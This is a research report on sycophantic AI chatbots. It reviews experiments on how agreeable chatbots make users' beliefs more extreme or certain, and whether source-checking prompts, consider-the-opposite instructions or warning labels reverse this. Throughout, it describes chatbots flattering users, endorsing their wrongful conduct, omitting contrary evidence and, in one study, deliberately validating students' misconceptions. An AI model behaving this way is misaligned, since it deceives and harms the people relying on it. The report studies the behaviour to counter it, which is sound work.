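# Do prompts to seek outside sources undo beliefs strengthened by agreeable AI?

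## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI chatbots often agree with their users, who can come away holding their opinions more firmly. Psychologists and educators have developed three remedies for misinformation and biased judgement: teaching people to check other sources, asking them to consider that they might be wrong, and reminding them to think about accuracy. This report asks whether any of these can reverse the effect of an agreeable chatbot on a person's beliefs, which is a fairly new question.

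Suppose a woman has begun to think that her town should close its centre to cars. She has read one article and talked to a neighbour. She puts the idea to a chatbot, which tells her it is well founded and adds reasons she had not thought of. It leaves out the towns where shops lost trade after such a closure. She ends the chat more certain than she was at the start, and then notices small print under the last reply that reads "check other sources".

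Real products carry lines like this. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a design example with a screenshot from January 2025, shows a notice on the chatbot's landing page that Gemini can make mistakes, "so double-check it". In November 2025 Google was testing a larger notice under the AI-written summaries in its search engine. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025), it told users that "It's a good idea to check info in multiple places". Both notices address possible mistakes in an answer. The woman has a different problem, because she may be more certain than her evidence allows even if every sentence she read is true.

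### Agreement and entrenchment

Researchers call this tendency in chatbots sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. Agreeing with a user who is right is not excessive. Here, an agreeable chatbot is one that affirms the user's view or conduct whether or not this is warranted.

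In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that sycophancy varies in its target (the user's position, or the user as a person) and in how open it is. Forty-four of the papers cover models that abandon a correct factual answer to side with a user's error. Thirty cover open endorsement of an opinion or preference, and 16 cover models that favour the user's leaning more quietly, through framing, selective evidence or omission. The woman's chatbot did both of the last two. A model's ranking can depend on which kind of sycophancy is tested. One benchmark, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while another, which looks at validation in personal advice, ranks it as the least. The results of an experiment on agreeable chatbots therefore apply mainly to the kind of agreement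 its designers built in.

Researchers usually make a chatbot agreeable by giving the model written instructions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes three versions that recur in this research. The agreeable version supports the user's views and reasoning, the neutral version presents several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questions the user's view and offers counterarguments.

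Entrenchment is a rise in the extremity of a user's belief, or in the user's certainty about it, without better evidence for it. Someone who moves from "somewhat in favour" to "strongly in favour" has become more extreme. Certainty is how sure the person is that the position is right, and it can rise while the person stays at "somewhat in favour". Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that agreeable chatbots raise both, which they measured with separate questions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that participants in the 2025 study's first experiment rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the chat.

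The two need separate questions because they can move in opposite directions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), about 1,500 people made decisions on matters such as investing, giving and forecasting, some of them after chatting with a mildly sycophantic model. The chat brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, but it also made those people more confident. That rise in confidence may not be entrenchment in the full sense, because the chat also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so some of the extra confidence was probably justified.

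### What each remedy asks of a person

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about its author or its claims. The technique comes from professional fact-checkers. The Digital Inquiry Group, which publishes a curriculum called Civic Online Reasoning, sums up their habits in three questions: "Who's behind the information?", "What's the evidence?" and "What do other sources say?" *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, describes a sample lesson in which a teacher displays a charity's website and judges it only by its .com address, very simple text and prominent donation buttons. Students then open new tabs and find that outside evaluators rate the charity highly. They do the same for a post by a physician with more than 280,000 followers and find repeated warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration about illegal health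 claims.

Under a consider-the-opposite instruction, people rethink evidence they already have rather than seek outside sources. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In their experiment, people with strong views on the death penalty read studies for and against its power to deter murder. Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, quotes the instruction, which was to ask themselves at each step whether they "would have made the same high or low evaluations" if the same study had come out the other way. The comparison group was asked to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", which gave them a goal but no method. For the woman with the traffic plan, most of the evidence she would rethink now comes from the chatbot.

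An accuracy nudge is a short reminder or question that draws attention to whether something is true. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, list several kinds. The one they tested most often has people rate the accuracy of a single neutral headline before they see the headlines that matter. Another asks how important it is to them to share only accurate news. The nudge supplies neither facts nor a method, so it relies on people being able to tell true from false once they think about it. That is a reasonable assumption for an absurd headline, but a less safe one for a fluent argument for something the reader already half believes. The categories overlap a little, since Pennycook and Rand also count a short list of digital literacy tips as an accuracy prompt.

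Chatbot experiments have more often tested a warning label, which tells users that the chatbot may agree with them even when they are wrong. Users must work out for themselves what to do with that information.

Advice to check outside sources can range from a course of lessons to a brief message. When Wineburg and colleagues piloted their lessons with 441 high-school students, six teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months, after a day of training. The team concluded that it should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and gave lateral reading more of the time. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, put similar advice in a pop-up that people saw before judging a single social media post. The median participant in their first experiment finished the study in five minutes. A line under a chatbot's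 reply is much more like the pop-up than the lessons, so we can't assume that classroom results apply to it. A prompt can also fail in two ways, since people may ignore it, or they may follow it and still believe what they believed before. Panizza and colleagues recorded both whether people searched and how accurately they judged the post, so their data can distinguish these failures.

All of this work started from web pages, research summaries or headlines. Researchers call it transfer when a remedy also works on a kind of material or belief it wasn't designed for. Transfer to chatbots can't be assumed. "Who's behind the information?" is an excellent question about an unfamiliar website, but for a chatbot the answer is a well-known technology company, and knowing this does little to settle whether a town should close its centre to cars. The woman would have to look up the claims themselves,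 and she first has to suspect that something is missing.

### Opinions of the chatbot, beliefs and conduct

Studies of these remedies measure three kinds of outcome that summaries often conflate: what people think of the chatbot, what they believe about the topic they discussed, and what they do.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures all three in one questionnaire. Its 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an agreeable chatbot. They then rated the chatbot, including how objective its responses seemed and how likely they were to use it again. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether their own behaviour in the conflict was "in the right or in the wrong". They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

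Strictly speaking, those last items measure intentions. Pennycook and Rand's experiments also rely on what people say they would share. Conlon and Schwardmann come closer to measuring behavior, since many of their participants' choices involved real money, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger.

Success on one kind of outcome is weak evidence of success on the others. The woman might decide that her chatbot is a flatterer and still find its arguments good, because she has adopted them as her own. Similarly, the case for accuracy nudges starts from the observation that people often share false headlines through inattention, even when they can tell them from true ones if asked. A nudge that stops this sharing may leave their beliefs unchanged.

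### How to read the numbers

Experiments use different scales, so researchers compare results by converting them into effect sizes. The most common effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.2 means that about 58 percent of the treated group score above the untreated group's average, and a d of 0.5 means that about 69 percent do. With no effect, it would be 50 percent. The measure g is d corrected for small samples and is read the same way.

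Every estimate comes with a margin of error, usually a 95 percent confidence interval. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. For one of the warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, the estimated effect on people's belief that they were in the right was −0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.02. Because the interval includes both zero and −0.20, the warning may have done nothing or may have had a small benefit. "No significant effect" often means only that a study could not rule out either possibility.

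Reviews that pool many studies sometimes add a prediction interval, which is wider than the confidence interval and shows the range of results the next study might find. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 studies of training in judging sources and got an average g of 0.42, with a prediction interval from −0.33 to 1.17. Such training helps on average, but a particular programme could help a lot or do some harm.

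Discernment is the difference between how much a person believes or shares true items and how much they believe or share false ones. Across Pennycook and Rand's 20 experiments, average willingness to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.396 for true headlines and 0.341 for false ones, a gap of 0.055. After an accuracy prompt, the figures were 0.404 and 0.309, a gap of 0.095. Both figures are needed because a remedy that makes people distrust everything also reduces the sharing of false headlines. The gap grew by about four points on a hundred-point scale. Pennycook and Rand correctly report this as a 71.7 percent improvement in discernment, but the percentage is large because the starting gap was small.

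### What it means to undo a belief change

To say that a remedy undoes the effect of an agreeable chatbot, one needs three groups of people and the average belief score of each. Let A be the average after an agreeable chat, R the average after an agreeable chat plus the remedy, and N the average among people who had no such chat. The chatbot's effect is A − N, the part that the remedy removes is A − R, and the share undone is

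(A − R) / (A − N)

In an invented example, support for a person's starting view is scored on a scale where 100 is the strongest possible. Scores are relative to the starting view because otherwise supporters and opponents who both became more extreme would cancel out. If A = 70, R = 67 and N = 60, the chatbot added ten points and the remedy removed three, so the share undone is 30 percent. The share would be 100 percent if R were 60 and −20 percent if R were 72. A negative share is a backfire, meaning that people end up more extreme with the remedy than without it. The same calculation can be done for certainty, and the result may differ.

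The choice of N greatly affects how much a remedy appears to undo. Rathje and colleagues had a comparison group chat about cats and dogs, and Conlon and Schwardmann had people decide without any chat. Either group gives a usable baseline, but people who talked to a challenging chatbot do not, because it pushes them the other way. If that chatbot brought the average in the invented example down to 55 and someone used that figure as N, the same three-point remedy would appear to undo only 20 percent.

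Few experiments contain all three groups. Rathje and colleagues included groups A and N but tested none of the three remedies. Ibrahim and colleagues included A and R but not N, because everyone in their experiment talked to the agreeable chatbot. We can therefore tell from their data whether a warning changed beliefs, but not what share of the chatbot's effect it removed.

Partial undoing is also hard to detect. If the spread of scores in the invented example is 20 points, the chatbot's effect is a d of 0.5 and the remedy's is 0.15. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people for each group to detect a difference of that size. A study with 100 people per group would most likely miss a remedy that undid nearly a third of a medium-sized effect, and might well report that the remedy did not work.

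The formula does not include trust in the chatbot. If a remedy makes people think less of the chatbot but leaves the average belief at 70, the share undone is zero. The warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested came close to this result, changing people's opinions of the chatbot more than their beliefs.

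## Four views on how to loosen beliefs an agreeable chatbot has strengthened

Research suggests four answers for someone like the woman with the traffic plan. She could learn to check what she reads against other sources, or a prompt could get her to question her own reasoning. The company behind the chatbot could make it less agreeable. Or there may be little to fix, because chatbot users already discount the flattery.

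Advocates of checking and of prompting were not writing about chatbots, so their arguments apply to chatbots only by inference. A line under each reply reading "check other sources" is a convenient test case because the four views imply different effects.

### Teach people to check elsewhere

The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched students, historians and professional fact-checkers evaluate information online. According to *ReadProbe* (2023), which presents a software tool for lateral reading, the fact-checkers read laterally, quickly leaving the original page and opening new tabs, while the others stayed and read. The fact-checkers judged more accurately and took less time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, since historians are careful readers by profession. The argument for lateral reading is that whoever runs a website controls everything on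 it, including its design and references, so a person who studies the page closely is studying material chosen by the people whose reliability is in doubt.

A chat plausibly has the same weakness. The chatbot supplies the arguments, and if the woman asks whether it has left anything out, the chatbot answers that too. Unlike follow-up questions, a search for towns that have tried such a closure takes her to other sources.

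Wineburg, McGrew and Joel Breakstone hold that people need to be taught how to judge sources. Fendt and colleagues agree that good strategies for this do not come naturally, even to many highly educated people. Their review also lists the cues that readers fall back on, including a familiar name and agreement with what the reader already believes, and an agreeable chatbot from a well-known company offers both.

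The psychologists Anastasia Kozyreva and Ralph Hertwig, who have written with Wineburg about information overload, place lateral reading within a broader approach called boosting, which builds skills that people can use for their own ends. A nudge instead changes the setting in which people choose, so its effect is likely to end when the setting changes back. Part of the argument for boosting is that it respects autonomy, because it works only if people understand what they are learning and decide to use it. They can also use the skill on any website or chatbot, including those whose makers have no interest in helping. But boosting takes teaching time, and it doesn't benefit people who never get the lessons.

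On this reasoning, a prompt to check other sources is a reminder to use a skill, so it should do little for people who never learned what to look for and more for people who have had lessons. Trained people should also check more often than untrained people when there is no prompt.

How well the skill would carry over to chatbots depends on what lateral reading involves. Fendt and colleagues define it as judging a source mainly by what third parties say about it, while mostly disregarding its content. The woman would need to compare a reply's claims with other accounts. Historians call this corroboration, and Fendt and colleagues classify it under a separate approach, historical thinking. *ReadProbe* notes that lateral reading has no universally accepted definition and treats cross-referencing several sources as its core. If students learn to cross-reference, their lessons should be more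 useful with chatbots than lessons about who is behind a page.

### Redirect people's own thinking

Lord, Lepper and Preston studied people who had evidence from both sides in front of them and still favoured their own side. Imagining the opposite result might correct this bias by making the neglected possibility concrete, whereas more information would not obviously help. The method needs no trustworthy outside source. It might also help with questions that no source can settle, such as how much inconvenience to drivers the woman should accept for cleaner air.

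Pennycook and Rand attribute the sharing of false news to inattention. Most people say it is important to share only accurate news, so reminding them about accuracy doesn't require changing what they want. A reminder can also stop a false story before it spreads, and no company or government has to decide what is true.

Both arguments rely on abilities people already have, but they differ on what is missing. Pennycook and Rand say it is attention to accuracy. Lord and colleagues say people can try hard to be accurate and still fail because they have not considered an alternative. In their experiment, asking people to be objective, which is close to an accuracy nudge, was less effective than asking them to consider the opposite.

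Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. According to *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), the prevailing view is that situational cues can change a person's humility about a particular issue, but their general humility is hard to alter. The paper argues that changing general humility may take structured practice in evaluating knowledge and disagreement. A short prompt under a chatbot's reply is a situational cue, so at best it would probably loosen the belief under discussion for a while.

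If inattention is the problem, the "check other sources" line could help even people who never leave the chat, by making them wonder whether the reply is true. But that would not help the woman if every sentence she read was true. An approach based on Lord and colleagues would replace the line with a question such as "What would you think if trade had fallen in every town that tried this?" Unlike "check other sources", this gives her an alternative to reason about.

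### Change the chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues write about agreeable chatbots directly, so their argument requires less extrapolation. They argue that sycophancy may be harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns users' views of themselves rather than a claim about the outside world. They also cite earlier work suggesting that flattery between people continues to shape behaviour even when its target recognises it as insincere.

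They offer several explanations of why warnings might change what people think of a chatbot but not how much it influences them. A warning appeals to deliberate judgement, while the influence may come from feeling understood and cared for. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A warning may also make users wrongly feel they understand how the system works, and other researchers have linked that feeling to greater reliance on the system's advice. These are hypotheses, because the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

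*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a theoretical model. It shows that even a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires can become dangerously confident in something false. *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that this holds even if the user knows that the chatbot might be sycophantic and sees only true information. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to pass on. The model shows that awareness is not always enough to prevent false confidence, but a simulation cannot establish how often this happens to real users.

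People may also struggle to notice that a chatbot is being agreeable. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, the researcher Sun explains that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but may find a chatbot more authentic when it quietly shifts its opinions towards theirs in a neutral tone.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend improving the chatbot's behaviour. It could include several perspectives, or ask questions that help users reason before it validates anything. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that researchers who did related work on personal advice want stricter standards and believe developers can make models less sycophantic. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, they also want models' behaviour audited before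 release.

Relying on this has two drawbacks. People in that research preferred the agreeable chatbot, so companies may be reluctant to change it. And a better chatbot mainly keeps new beliefs from being strengthened, but does nothing for a belief the woman already holds unless she raises the subject again.

On this view, a "check other sources" line would lower people's trust in the chatbot but leave their beliefs roughly unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether notices that a chatbot "may make mistakes" are similarly limited. A request to check differs somewhat from a warning because someone who acts on it may find new evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues' reasoning applies most clearly to users who read the line and stay in the chat.

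### Leave ordinary use mostly alone

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that regular users know chatbots are sycophantic and adjust for it. In their experiment, about 62 percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, or roughly five in eight, favoured the user's initial leaning. If the woman has come to expect five arguments for any idea of hers and three against, she learns nothing from that split about whether the plan is good. If she gets four and four, she should conclude that the plan is weaker than she thought. She can also learn from the arguments themselves, including those against, so a biased adviser could still leave people better informed.

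The adjustment fails when a chatbot is more agreeable than the user is used to. The version that Conlon and Schwardmann instructed to be more sycophantic raised supporting considerations about 77 percent of the time, or roughly six in eight, and a user who expects five in eight will mistake the sixth for real support. The adjustment also fails when the user doesn't expect any bias, which Conlon and Schwardmann think may be true of people who seldom use AI.

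They also see little sign that the market is making chatbots more sycophantic. None of the 102 other models they queried was as sycophantic as their more sycophantic version, they found no upward trend since 2024, and their participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more agreeable one. This partly answers the worry that demand for flattery will keep pushing companies towards it, although people may still like the current amount of flattery.

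Conlon and Schwardmann do not discuss prompts to check sources, but their work suggests that such prompts would probably change little for experienced users of ordinary chatbots. The prompts might help newcomers or people using an unusually agreeable chatbot. They could also do harm if they led people to dismiss useful advice.

The main reason for caution is that their chats lasted at most four minutes and concerned tasks participants had only just read about. People who learn to allow for a chatbot's habits in a short exchange about an investment may not do so over weeks of conversation about a grievance or a political cause.

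### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can address.

1. How much entrenchment is there? If ordinary chatbots cause very little, then A − N in the formula for the share undone is close to zero, and no remedy can show much benefit. Conlon and Schwardmann expect this for most use. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which compared four versions of a chatbot ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic, found no overall difference in how often users changed their opinions. Rathje and colleagues did find entrenchment, with chatbots instructed to validate people's politics. Part of the dispute is about the comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the work on personal conflicts had no group without a chat, only one that talked to a chatbot instructed not to be sycophantic.

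2. Does entrenchment come from one-sided evidence or from feeling validated? Lateral reading can supply missing evidence, but it has no obvious effect on the feeling of being understood. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the feeling matters. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Both could be right about different outcomes, since Hedrih reports that Rathje and colleagues traced people's enjoyment of agreeable chatbots to validation.

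3. Do people check, and what do they find? Fendt and colleagues cite research suggesting that few people make the effort to check a source unless they have a motive or an incentive, and someone who has just heard that she is right has less motive than most. If she does search, she may type "benefits of car-free town centres" and collect more of the same. The case for teaching requires both steps to go well.

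4. Do prompts to think reach beliefs that people hold as their own? Pennycook and Rand developed accuracy nudges for headlines that someone else wrote. After a long chat, the woman's case for the closure is partly her own work, and doubting it means doubting her own judgement. Consider-the-opposite instructions have a better claim here, because Lord and colleagues tested theirs on people with strong views about the death penalty. Even so, those participants were judging studies by strangers, and had not just spent an hour hearing that their reasoning was sound.

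5. Does any effect last? Advocates of boosting expect a learned skill to outlive the lesson, whereas a prompt may need repeating, and users may stop noticing it. A change to the chatbot lasts until the company alters the model again. The answer also depends on how long entrenchment lasts. If it fades within days without help, a remedy has to work quickly to be worth anything, and if it builds up over months of use, one good afternoon of doubt will not go far.

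### Which views fit together

Someone can favour both teaching and prompts. Considering the opposite could come before the prompt to search, because a person who has imagined the plan failing has something specific to look for. These approaches are also compatible with changing the chatbot, since one can try to prevent new entrenchment while helping people whose beliefs are already entrenched.

Some proposals belong to more than one view. *ReadProbe* uses a language model to support lateral reading, so it changes the technology to help people check claims. The UK AI Security Institute found that users who ask a question get less sycophantic replies than users who assert an opinion. Teaching people to ask "What happened when towns closed their centres to cars?" would therefore be a boost that works by changing how the chatbot replies.

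These views conflict most over whether knowing about the flattery protects people. Conlon and Schwardmann think it largely does in ordinary use, but Ibrahim and colleagues found little sign that a warning helped. Both could be right, because users may learn from experience how much to discount a chatbot's agreement, while a label tells them only that they should discount it somewhat. The chatbot in the warning experiment also had instructions to treat users' conduct as justified, so it may have been more agreeable than participants were used to. The topics differed too, and people may be better at discounting advice about money than reassurance that they behaved well in a quarrel.

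## How far agreeable chatbots entrench beliefs

Estimates of A − N, the agreeable chatbot's own effect on belief, vary widely. Agreeable chatbots have moved political opinions by a few percentage points and people's judgements of their own quarrels by one point on a seven-point scale. But across a large set of economic decisions, an ordinary, mildly agreeable chatbot moved people slightly away from their initial positions. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers compared the agreeable chatbot with.

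### Political opinions

The most direct evidence is in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, where Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. The first used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had 1,083 participants in the United States, roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans. According to Hedrih, three groups had a short conversation about gun control, one with a chatbot given no special instructions, one with an agreeable chatbot and one with a challenging chatbot. A fourth group had the chat about cats and dogs that serves as the baseline N. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this design with a newer model, GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

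*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses probability theory to explain why certainty would rise.

The challenging chatbot had the opposite effect, but the abstract doesn't make clear what the decrease is relative to. Rathje and colleagues write there only that such chatbots "decreased" extremity and certainty, which could mean a drop from before the chat to after it. Iyer quotes a more specific passage from the paper, which gives a "2.28-point decrease in extremity compared to the control condition". On that wording, people whose politics were questioned ended up less extreme than people who chatted about pets, so the challenge itself had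 a moderating effect.

If both extremity figures are relative to the pet conversation and come from the same experiment, the agreeable and challenging groups ended up about five points apart (2.68 + 2.28 = 4.96). Only a little over half of that gap is entrenchment, so a study that compared just those two groups, with no neutral group, would make the effect look nearly twice as large as it is.

Rathje and colleagues had expected the chatbot without special instructions to make people more extreme too, but its effect was not statistically significant. Iyer takes this to mean that the default model was not sycophantic in that experiment. Another possibility is that its effect was too small to detect, since even the chatbot told to validate people had only a modest effect.

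How modest these effects are depends on how much individual scores vary. For illustration, if the standard deviation were 25 points, the change in extremity would have a d of about 0.11 and the change in certainty about 0.16. A remedy that removed half of the added extremity would then have a d of about 0.05. Researchers would need roughly 5,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that from final scores alone. They would need far fewer if they adjusted for starting scores, because most people's views on abortion or gun control hardly change during a short chat.

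An average shift of 2.68 points could mean that nearly everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved by about 27 points. The second pattern would be much more worrying. It would also make remedies harder to judge, because a remedy that worked well for those few people would barely change the average.

Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. If the woman with the traffic plan thinks her chatbot was even-handed, she has little reason to follow a small-print prompt to check outside sources.

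A smaller experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* is less clear. Its 200 participants discussed stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of a chatbot. The experiment found no difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions, but this is weak evidence because each version had only about 50 users. Counting changed opinions can also hide entrenchment, since the count may treat moves towards the middle and towards the extreme alike. However, people who talked to the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary version. It is hard to know whether the accuracy-focused version lowered people's confidence or the ordinary one kept it up, because the experiment had no group without a chatbot.

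### One-sided facts or bare validation

An agreeable chatbot usually both praises the user's view and supplies reasons for it. Rathje and colleagues separated these effects in their third experiment, which had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They made two versions of the agreeable chatbot, one that gave facts about the topic and one that only validated the user's view. They also made two versions of the challenging chatbot, one that gave facts and one that only disagreed.

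When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to the challenging one. Iyer reports that the two groups did not differ when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that presenting facts one-sidedly drove the changes in both extremity and certainty.

That is encouraging for lateral reading, at least in principle, since outside sources can supply the facts that a chatbot left out.

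The comparison is between agreeable and challenging chatbots, so some of the difference that appeared with facts may have come from challenging facts making people's views less extreme. The two versions without facts did not differ significantly, but validation may still have a small effect on belief, or one that takes longer than a single conversation to appear.

The link Conlon and Schwardmann found between the balance of arguments and people's choices supports the same conclusion. People also moved further from their initial leaning when the chatbot stated more objective facts, and there was no sign that flattery made them more receptive to criticism.

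### Quarrels with other people

Facts matter less when the question is whether someone behaved badly towards a friend. Cheng and colleagues studied this kind of belief, and first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

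Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum, without knowing how the forum had voted. They then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues steered them towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to leave room for beliefs to change.

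The table gives the difference between the agreeable and disapproving replies in points on a seven-point scale, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Written dispute, reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
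| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The live chat is closest to ordinary use, and its effects are the smallest. If its two groups were equal in size, the standard deviations implied by the intervals are about 1.6 points for being in the right and 1.9 for willingness to repair, which gives effects of roughly d = 0.6 and d = −0.26. The first is slightly above a conventional medium effect, and the second is about half as large. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

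These differences do not measure A − N, because the comparison chatbot disapproved of what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but they found that people often read neutral replies as quiet endorsement. Without one, we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them reconsider.

There is one hint that disapproval caused a fair amount of the effect. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, the agreeable chatbot had not led people to blame the other person more, nor made them worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking are not the same as feeling in the right, so this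 doesn't contradict the results of Cheng and colleagues. But it suggests that the effect of an agreeable chatbot on a quarrel is smaller than it looks in the table.

It is also hard to tell which live-chat participants ended up with an unwarranted belief. In the written disputes, the forum's vote is at least some evidence that the person was in the wrong. The live chats were about real conflicts that only one side had described, with no vote to compare against, so some participants may have been right to feel surer.

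In the written experiments, participants rated a reply as less trustworthy and lower in quality when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much as when they believed a person had. A warmer or cooler tone didn't change the effect either. Participants who thought the adviser was more objective were more strongly affected.

### Misconceptions with a right answer

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) looked at beliefs that are plainly true or false. They gave 24 students who were new to machine learning two programs to repair, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. They had planted four mistakes in each. One mistake in the income program was that one category had ten times as many examples as the other.

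Every student used two chatbots in turn. For both chatbots, a separate AI model inferred from the student's messages what they had misunderstood. One chatbot then validated the misunderstanding, and the other corrected it. The researchers wanted the two to behave alike when a student had nothing wrong. Students took true-or-false quizzes before and after each task to measure how their beliefs had changed.

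With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed unhelpful advice more often, and did worse at the task. They still rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they had noticed no difference between them.

The experiment had a very small sample of 24 people. Because the comparison chatbot corrected mistakes, the results show that misconceptions survived more often with the agreeable chatbot, not that they grew stronger. I would still give the experiment some weight on the question of outside evidence. The students could run their program after each change to see how accurately it predicted, independently of the chatbot's opinion, but having this check available did not protect them from the bad advice.

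### Decisions after an ordinary chat

The main evidence against widespread entrenchment comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. Each participant faced ten decisions drawn from a set of thirty. After reading about a decision, such as how much money to send to a stranger, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then made their final choice, either without a chat or after chatting with an ordinary chatbot or a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

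If AI advice entrenches people, it should widen the gap between the average choices of those who leaned in opposite directions. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet the gap was 0.22 standard deviations narrower among people who chatted with it than among people who had no chat, so each side moved about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other if both moved equally. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in ten of the thirty tasks, and there was comparable evidence of widening in only one.

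The gap was 59 points with the more sycophantic version, compared with 29 with the less sycophantic one. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap significantly less, so participants were not immune to sycophancy. But the gap was still not significantly wider than it was without any chat.

Few researchers expected this result. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 academics in the social and computer sciences, 82.3 percent predicted that AI advice would push people's beliefs further apart.

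The most likely explanation is that people learned something. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less, which is consistent with regular users adjusting for sycophancy. Neither the time spent chatting nor the number of questions the chatbot asked made a difference. This is slight evidence against remedies that work only by making people stop and think, but it is correlational, and nobody in the experiment was prompted to reconsider.

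Some participants may well have become more extreme, even if the average participant did not. Because confidence rose, the experiment is less reassuring about certainty than about extremity.

### Why the results can coexist

The experiments' findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Neither Rathje and colleagues, who studied political conversations, nor Conlon and Schwardmann, who studied decisions, found that an ordinary chatbot made people more extreme than those who had no relevant chat. The clear signs of entrenchment come from chatbots instructed to be agreeable, comparisons with a chatbot that disapproved, or both.

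Cheng and colleagues checked that the agreeable model in their live chat endorsed users' conduct about as often as leading commercial models did, which is a reason not to dismiss such chatbots as artificial. The same chatbot may be fairly balanced on gun control but very indulgent about a quarrel with a flatmate. So an ordinary chatbot might have little effect on the woman's views on traffic and rather more on her view of the neighbour who opposes the plan.

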